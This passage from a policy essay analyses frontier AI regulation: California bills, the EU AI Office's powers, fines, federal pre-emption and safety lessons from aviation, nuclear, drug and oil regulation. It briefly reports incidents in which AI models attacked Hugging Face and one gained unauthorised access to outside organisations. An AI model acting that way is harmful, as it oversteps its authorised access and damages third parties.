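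Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think it could, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and wider agreements. Some of their criticisms come from wanting the bill to be stricter. They worry that developers could choose whichever way of counting operations makes their research share look smallest, and that start-ups could use a developer's newest model for AI research and pass the results back. They also doubt that fines would be large enough. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a share of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that share blank as well.

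Some people object that rules like these favour the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off than their smaller rivals. This reply is strong for SB 27, which exempts anyone spending less than $1 billion a year. It is weaker for a licence, because a newcomer that has just reached the threshold pays about as much for its first application as an established company with a compliance department.

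Officials might also set the limits badly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz admits that a year earlier this worry would have kept him from endorsing such a bill. He supports it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, so a reader who expects it much later has less reason to accept the risk. To people who fear losing a race with China, supporters reply that a state law can allow time for federal and international limits, which assumes that other governments will use that time.

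### A model that never leaves the company

A licence to release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if thousands of copies were working on the design of its next model. China's filing rules would not cover it either, nor would Executive Order 14409, which invites the government to examine a model before it goes to trusted partners. An unreleased model can still do damage outside the company, as happened when two models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face.

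A licence to train would cover the model from the start, but officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. AB 1 and the SAFE AI Act instead require tests before internal use. Such a requirement needs a clear definition of when internal use begins, because engineers use a model from the first day of training, if only to see how well it answers. A workable rule might be that internal use begins when the model can change the company's code, reach its networks or run experiments without a person approving each step.

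SB 27 also gives companies less reason to keep their best models secret, because they can sell a new version immediately but must wait before using it for research. If the waiting period were 90 days and a developer adjusted its best model every month, the wait would keep restarting. The developer would have to freeze a copy and use that for research, at least three months behind its newest version. Customers could then discover a dangerous flaw before the company's own researchers relied on the model, but the customers would also be the first people harmed by it.

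Developers can object that a delay would deprive their security teams of the best tools while attackers use whatever they can get. Lifland and colleagues can answer that SB 27 exempts safety and security work. But developers could relabel some capabilities work as safety work to qualify for the exemption, since a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

### Weights that anyone can download

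Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order to the developer can recall them. SB 1047 therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A duty that covered every copy would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models, because no developer could comply after the first download.

Officials could still order cloud companies to stop hosting the model. A large attack may need many rented chips, so such an order could limit the damage, but it would not affect someone running the model on their own machines. For open weights, the useful decision comes before release. An authority could first approve a model for sale through the developer's servers, then approve it for download some months later, after seeing how people misuse it.

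Developers and researchers who favour open weights argue that publishing weights lets outsiders study models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. They add that an American rule would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs. People who want approval before release can reply that most models would remain below the threshold, and that even a delay gives defenders time to repair software. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Chinese open-weight model just under the EU threshold, would also fall just below the 10^25 threshold in both California bills, even if its developer were in California.

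The same threshold creates a way around SB 27. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could do its AI research with models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the waiting period does not cover. As training becomes more efficient, such a model may soon outperform the larger, older models the developer is allowed to use. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

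California's November recommendations describe recursive self-improvement as a model being able to design its own successor without human input. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI", and reports early signs of it in current systems. A limit based on the first meaning might apply to nobody, while one based on the second would apply to every leading developer.

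| How the work happens | RSI in the narrow sense? | RSI in the broad sense? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer uses an AI assistant to write training code | No | Yes, if it speeds up the work |
| AI agents run experiments overnight, and researchers choose the next ones | No | Yes |
| Agents plan and run everything, and a manager approves each change | Unclear | Yes |
| Agents design and train the next model with nobody involved | Yes | Yes |

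The third row would cause the most trouble in court. If 200 agents each propose ten changes a day, the manager has 2,000 decisions to make in an eight-hour day, or about 14 seconds for each. That is enough time to click a button but not to understand the change. A developer could avoid the narrow definition by employing such a manager.

The definition matters most for an outright ban. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports on another package of 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium could forbid ordinary programming tools if the definition is too broad, or might take effect only after people had lost control of the process if it is too narrow.

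The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", but it would be hard to decide what counts as "meaningful". SB 27's cap is set in computing power, so officials would not have to decide whether a laboratory had reached RSI, but it restricts both harmless and dangerous research. A limit on the measured speed of progress would target the danger more directly, though estimates as imprecise as METR's for Anthropic could not settle most disputes.

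A more enforceable rule would specify what people must do. It could require a named researcher to choose the goal of each large training run, approve any change to the safeguards and explain both decisions to an embedded evaluator. If the researcher could not explain them, the run would have to stop.

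## Who enforces the rules, and at which level of government

An authority can enforce an order to stop a training run only if it knows about the run, has staff who can assess it, and can impose penalties that outweigh the gains from disobeying. The European Union, California and New York have given this job to very different bodies.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's powers in the order it would normally use them. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents and model reports. If these leave doubts, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from outside experts. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model,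 or withdraw it from the market. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for those refusals. A lower ceiling would be a mistake, because a provider whose documents proved a serious breach could save money by withholding them.

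The office used the first of these powers within weeks, sending formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

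Those incidents included the attack on Hugging Face and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

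The office has few people for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit at 36. One round of studies at eight developers would take the 16 person-years estimated earlier, or about 40 per cent of the unit's working time for a year. A panel of 60 independent scientists can help, but the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

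Christoph uses the EU's Digital Services Act as a guide to how fast the Commission might act. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after that law's duties began, but fined nobody in the first year. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Frontier developers may replace a model several times in two years, so binding commitments could do more for safety than a fine issued after the model has been retired.

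National authorities still supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office covers a system when one company built both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A national authority therefore supervises a start-up's CV-ranking tool if it is built on another company's model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single contact point would be (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

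### California and New York

SB 53 created no specialist AI regulator, so California relies on two existing bodies, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. The act gives neither of them a power like the one in Article 91, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas and sue under older laws, as the OpenAI case shows. A state attorney general's lawyers also handle many other kinds of cases, such as fraud and pollution.

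New York's dedicated office will be part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so the department is used to examining companies that know their own risks better than it does. Developers fund the office, so its budget can grow with the industry, but the office will have to compete with developers for staff.

| | EU AI Office | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
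| Getting information | Can demand documents and access to the model | Incident reports and summaries; subpoenas from the attorney general | Disclosure statements and incident reports |
| People and money | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them on AI safety | Existing agencies | New office, paid for by large developers |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
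| Can it order a model off the market? | Yes | Not under SB 53 | Not under the RAISE Act |

### What the fines are worth

California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. That is about ten and a half minutes' revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, and about 17 hours' revenue for a company at the state's $500 million revenue threshold. The EU could fine the larger developer up to $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

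A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

**p × F > G**

where p is the probability that the authority detects and proves the violation, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from it. Suppose the $50 billion developer has promised a six-week outside security test before each release. It skips the test, releases its model six weeks early and makes an extra $10 million a week, so G is $60 million.

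| Rule | Fine | Probability needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| A fine of $1 million a day for 42 days | $42 million | No probability is high enough |
| AI Act, maximum fine | $1.5 billion | Above 4 per cent |
| AI Act, a tenth of the maximum | $150 million | Above 40 per cent |

If the chance of detection were 10 per cent, a fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter this developer. California could raise its cap, but a court may hesitate to impose a huge fine for a broken testing promise that hurt nobody. Better detection is the other way to raise the expected cost, without harshly punishing the few companies that get caught. The AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool and its power to demand documents before anyone has proved a violation should both help.

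Low fines are especially weak at enforcing a duty to report. A company that expects an honest incident report to lead to a $50 million lawsuit has a financial reason to keep quiet and risk a $1 million fine. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the penalty for concealment much larger than the penalty for whatever the report reveals.

The number of violations a court counts can affect the total penalty more than the cap on each violation. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Yet in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications. If a court counted an AI developer's misleading safety claims the same way, the developer could owe far more under that law than under SB 53.

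Companies also lose money in ways that the formula leaves out. If the $50 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a 60-day withdrawal from that market would cost it about $1.6 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum EU fine. Bad publicity can also drive away customers and staff. But the threat of bad publicity deters violations only if outsiders can find out about them, so it depends on detection as much as a fine does.

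### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The US federal government has spent more than a year trying to stop states from enforcing rules like these. Under *pre-emption*, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a statute, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends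 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Butler is right that an order alone cannot do this, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress. States kept passing AI laws in the six months after the order (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

The main test in court ended without a ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and on 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter law based on consumer notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act once when they were filed.

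Without a federal statute, opponents of state AI laws have to rely mainly on the Constitution. They can argue that a state law places an undue burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California law on pork, even though almost all the pigs were raised in other states. A free speech argument may be a greater threat to transparency laws. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain content, because it compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53 also compels companies to publish information, though test results are closer to fact than opinion.

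In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes that the agency has this authority.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification with three years of pre-emption, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

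The two sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
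| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue.

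In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

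Pre-emption would strengthen protection on at least one point, because the bill treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and the three state laws do not. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, a state law with a shorter deadline would still apply.

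| State deadline | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days (California now) | 72 hours applies | 72 hours applies |
| 72 hours (New York) | 72 hours applies | 72 hours applies |
| 24 hours (California's AB 1, if it passes) | 72 hours applies | 24 hours applies in California |

Whole laws are harder to rank by strictness than deadlines are. A state law that required reports within 24 hours but didn't cover stolen model weights would be stricter than the federal bill on timing and weaker on coverage. If a court had to choose one law as a whole, the public would lose either the faster reporting or the broader coverage. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would keep the stricter version of each, but developers would have to follow a mixture of the two. The revised bill should specify which method courts should use, or companies and states will spend years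 arguing over it.

Congress has not been close to passing any of this. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

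### One national rule or many state ones

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues on economic grounds for a single national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

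This is poor evidence about frontier safety rules. Most of those 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would leave many of them in place. The three state frontier laws are also so similar that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents.

Other arguments for federal rules are stronger. A stolen model or an engineered pathogen can cause harm across state borders. Federal agencies hold the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build weapons, and only the federal government can negotiate with China or the EU. It is also odd for California's legislature to set safety policy for Americans who cannot vote in its elections.

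Supporters of state law can answer that Congress has passed nothing comparable, while the states have acted and begun to correct their mistakes. State enforcement is also a safeguard if federal officials lose interest or grow too close to the industry, since a California attorney general can sue a company that the White House would rather leave alone. For now, a federal floor looks better than a ceiling, because nobody yet knows which reporting rules or tests work best, and a ceiling would stop states from testing alternatives. With a floor, though, companies may again face conflicting demands, especially if states begin to require different safeguards in the models themselves.

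### How one jurisdiction's rule spreads

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, but rules also spread without legislation. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little to gain from waiting 15 days to tell California, and a safety plan published to comply with California law can be read anywhere. Legal scholars call the European version of this the "Brussels effect", after Anu Bradford's work on companies that apply EU rules worldwide because making one global product is cheaper than making separate versions.

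The effect is weaker when a company can treat one market differently. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. It is also disputed whether the AI Act applies when a developer uses a model internally in California without offering it in Europe. Even when the Act clearly applies, a fine is hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the EU. Trade policy is another limit. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

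### Licensed private regulators

Public bodies lack expertise, and each one's authority ends at its own border. To address both problems, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to buy regulatory services from one of these firms. The firms would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences. Several governments could license the same firm, so one set of rules could serve many countries. The paper's worked example is the danger that attackers could fool the AI in commercial drones.

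The government might set a limit on how much a model may help an untrained person attack a hospital. One private regulator could run trials with volunteers, while another could install software in the developer's systems to watch for suspicious requests. If the second method caught more attacks at a lower price, developers would switch to it without a legislature having to choose between the two.

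The FRONTIER Act and California's verification organisations both use part of this idea. Under the Act, federally licensed private verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, but they would not write the rules. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

Competition could also push standards down, because the developer chooses and pays its regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement with the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and many of their top ratings proved worthless in the 2008 financial crisis. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and removing licences from lax regulators.

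Drones crash often enough for officials to judge private regulators by comparing their clients' crash records. This method works badly for catastrophes because they are so rare. If a private regulator oversaw four developers, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, officials would wait about 250 years on average for the first one. They would have to judge the regulators by near misses, surprise inspections and repeated tests instead, which would require many of the same scarce experts the government had hoped to find in the private sector.

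## What aviation, nuclear power, medicines and offshore oil show

Governments already regulate several technologies that can kill many people at once. Before an airliner, a reactor, a medicine or, in British waters, an oil platform goes into use, the company behind it must convince a public authority that it is safe enough. People who want similar rules for AI often point to how safe some of these industries have become. All four have also had disasters that their regulators failed to prevent, and the reasons matter to anyone who wants to copy the rules.

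### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. For each system on board, the manufacturer lists the ways it could fail, judges how bad the effects would be and estimates how often each failure would happen. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these guideline figures:

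| Class of failure | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the work of British regulators on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one in 10 million hours for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

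**10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour**

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour came from a rough accident rate and two round-number assumptions. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved safe in service, but it doesn't accept the calculation alone. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a low calculated probability is not enough. With very few exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

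Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, so engineers combine parts that fail independently. If each of two computers fails about once in 30,000 hours, a rate testers can check, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer must also look for anything that could disable both computers at once, such as a fire or a shared programming mistake.

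Complex software has too many possible states to test, so the FAA instead accepts DO-178C, an industry standard for how programmers work. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, with stricter demands where a failure could do more harm. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record stems from a failure of software certified under this standard.

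Flying has become far safer. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that a passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The recent figure for the United States and the EU is 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation, but jet engines, radar and flight simulators also improved over those years, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of regulation.

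Independent investigation has also helped make flying safer. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of airliner crashes in the United States. Because it is separate from the FAA, it can blame the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent another accident, not to decide who should pay.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

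In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which Boeing added because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on both flights. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew struggled to raise it.

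The same aircraft had the same fault the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention switching off the power, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

The good record of DO-178C is little reassurance here, because MCAS responded to the false readings by moving the tail much as its design intended. Developers can use a software standard to show that code meets its requirements, even when those requirements are dangerous.

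The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how MCAS got through certification. Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. The company expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although most did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

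The FAA had also authorised some Boeing employees to check the aircraft on its behalf. In 2013 one of them agreed that Boeing should not present MCAS as a new function, because doing so could mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later caused the crashes, but the FAA never heard about these concerns. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents in this role perceived "undue pressure".

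Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the government's own inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA's guidance and processes had limitations, according to HSToday. An aircraft could therefore complete the whole process and still have a fatal flaw.

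The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, it estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months worldwide, and Congress then reformed the certification process, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* recounts.

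The reforms did not settle the problem of delegation. An expert panel that reported to the FAA found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and the Senate Commerce Committee noted continued reports of undue pressure on the employees who do the FAA's work. In January 2024 another 737 MAX had a mid-air accident, and investigators found that four critical bolts were missing. Walsh reports in *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* that the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month but later renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. The agency has too few people to do all the checking itself.

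AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Under California's SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, and the employees who run the tests have no duty to act for a regulator.

### Nuclear power

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a power reactor in the United States. It has to make its case in two ways, which Touzet and colleagues describe in their study of five industries.

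The *deterministic* analysis takes a short list of severe accidents, such as a break in a major cooling pipe, and assumes that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The design passes if the core stays cool enough, regardless of how probable the accident is.

The *probabilistic* analysis tries to cover everything that might go wrong. If a certain leak happens once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail on one occasion in 500, that sequence damages the core once in 500,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences and compare the total with a target. The NRC's guideline is no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Further stages estimate whether radioactive material would escape from the building and how many people it would harm.

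Engineers first applied this method to a whole reactor in WASH-1400, a 1975 US government study. Critics said it understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve, confusing instruments and operator mistakes. The official list of severe accidents had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the accident convinced many engineers that they needed the probabilistic method to find chains of smaller failures.

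The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the target rate of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, there would have been about two by now. Three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, wrecked five reactors. Chance could explain the difference between two and three. Five is harder to attribute to chance, but the three reactors at Fukushima did not fail independently, because one tsunami knocked out the emergency power for all of them. Even after seven decades, the record is too thin to show whether the industry meets the target. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, the regulator and the government.

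Researchers still dispute how much these rules cost. US reactors became several times more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because regulators changed their requirements while plants were half finished. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that costs had risen much less in some other countries and had fallen in South Korea, so expensive reactors are not inevitable. Critics replied that the study left out interest payments and relied on Korean figures that nobody outside the industry had audited. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the US increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the containment building's cost, because construction productivity had also fallen. Soft costs and the cost of safety rules overlap, since a new rule can create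 more work for supervisors. For AI lawmakers, the lesson is that changing requirements halfway through a project can cost more than keeping strict requirements constant.

### Medicines

The FDA requires a company to test a new medicine on people in stages, exposing more people only as evidence about the drug builds up. The company usually runs the first trials on 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. The next trials involve up to several hundred patients, and the last involve some 300 to 3,000, often with a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies for approval and has to show that the drug is safe and works.

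This system came out of two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set time, the company could go ahead. Around 1960 many pregnant women took a sedative called thalidomide, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better evidence. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and to prove that a drug works.

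Drug trials miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule implies only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, the side effect could still harm about 10,000 of them. Companies and regulators can also be slow to act on warnings from trials. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, stayed on the US market from 1999 to 2004. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

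Cautious regulation also harms people, but those who go without a useful drug are harder to count. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without that year's amendments. His model predicted little change, but the actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He also found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. He judged the net loss to patients comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

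Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, that it also happened in other countries, and that a simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the US figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, US regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Peltzman was probably right that the law did harm, but he seems to have blamed it for a decline that had several causes.

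### Offshore oil and the Nimrod

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump when another pump failed. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong.

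Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, had been enforcing detailed rules about equipment. Cullen wanted a different regulator, and he wanted operators to show how they controlled the risks. Since 1992, an operator has had to write a safety case for each platform, and the Health and Safety Executive must accept it before the platform can run. In it, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident and shows that it has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

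British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since. The United States kept a more prescriptive system, and in 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. One accident proves little about which system is better. But the US agency responsible for safety also collected the government's oil revenue, and it had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there. This suggests that neither the company nor the agency had read the plan very carefully.

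A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

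Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and the other organisations involved had not challenged its work properly. He found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document its safety rather than look for dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He suggested replacing the term "safety case" with "risk case" to encourage people to look for problems.

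AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe will be tempted to reuse an earlier safety case for the eleventh, changing only the model's name.

### How AI compares

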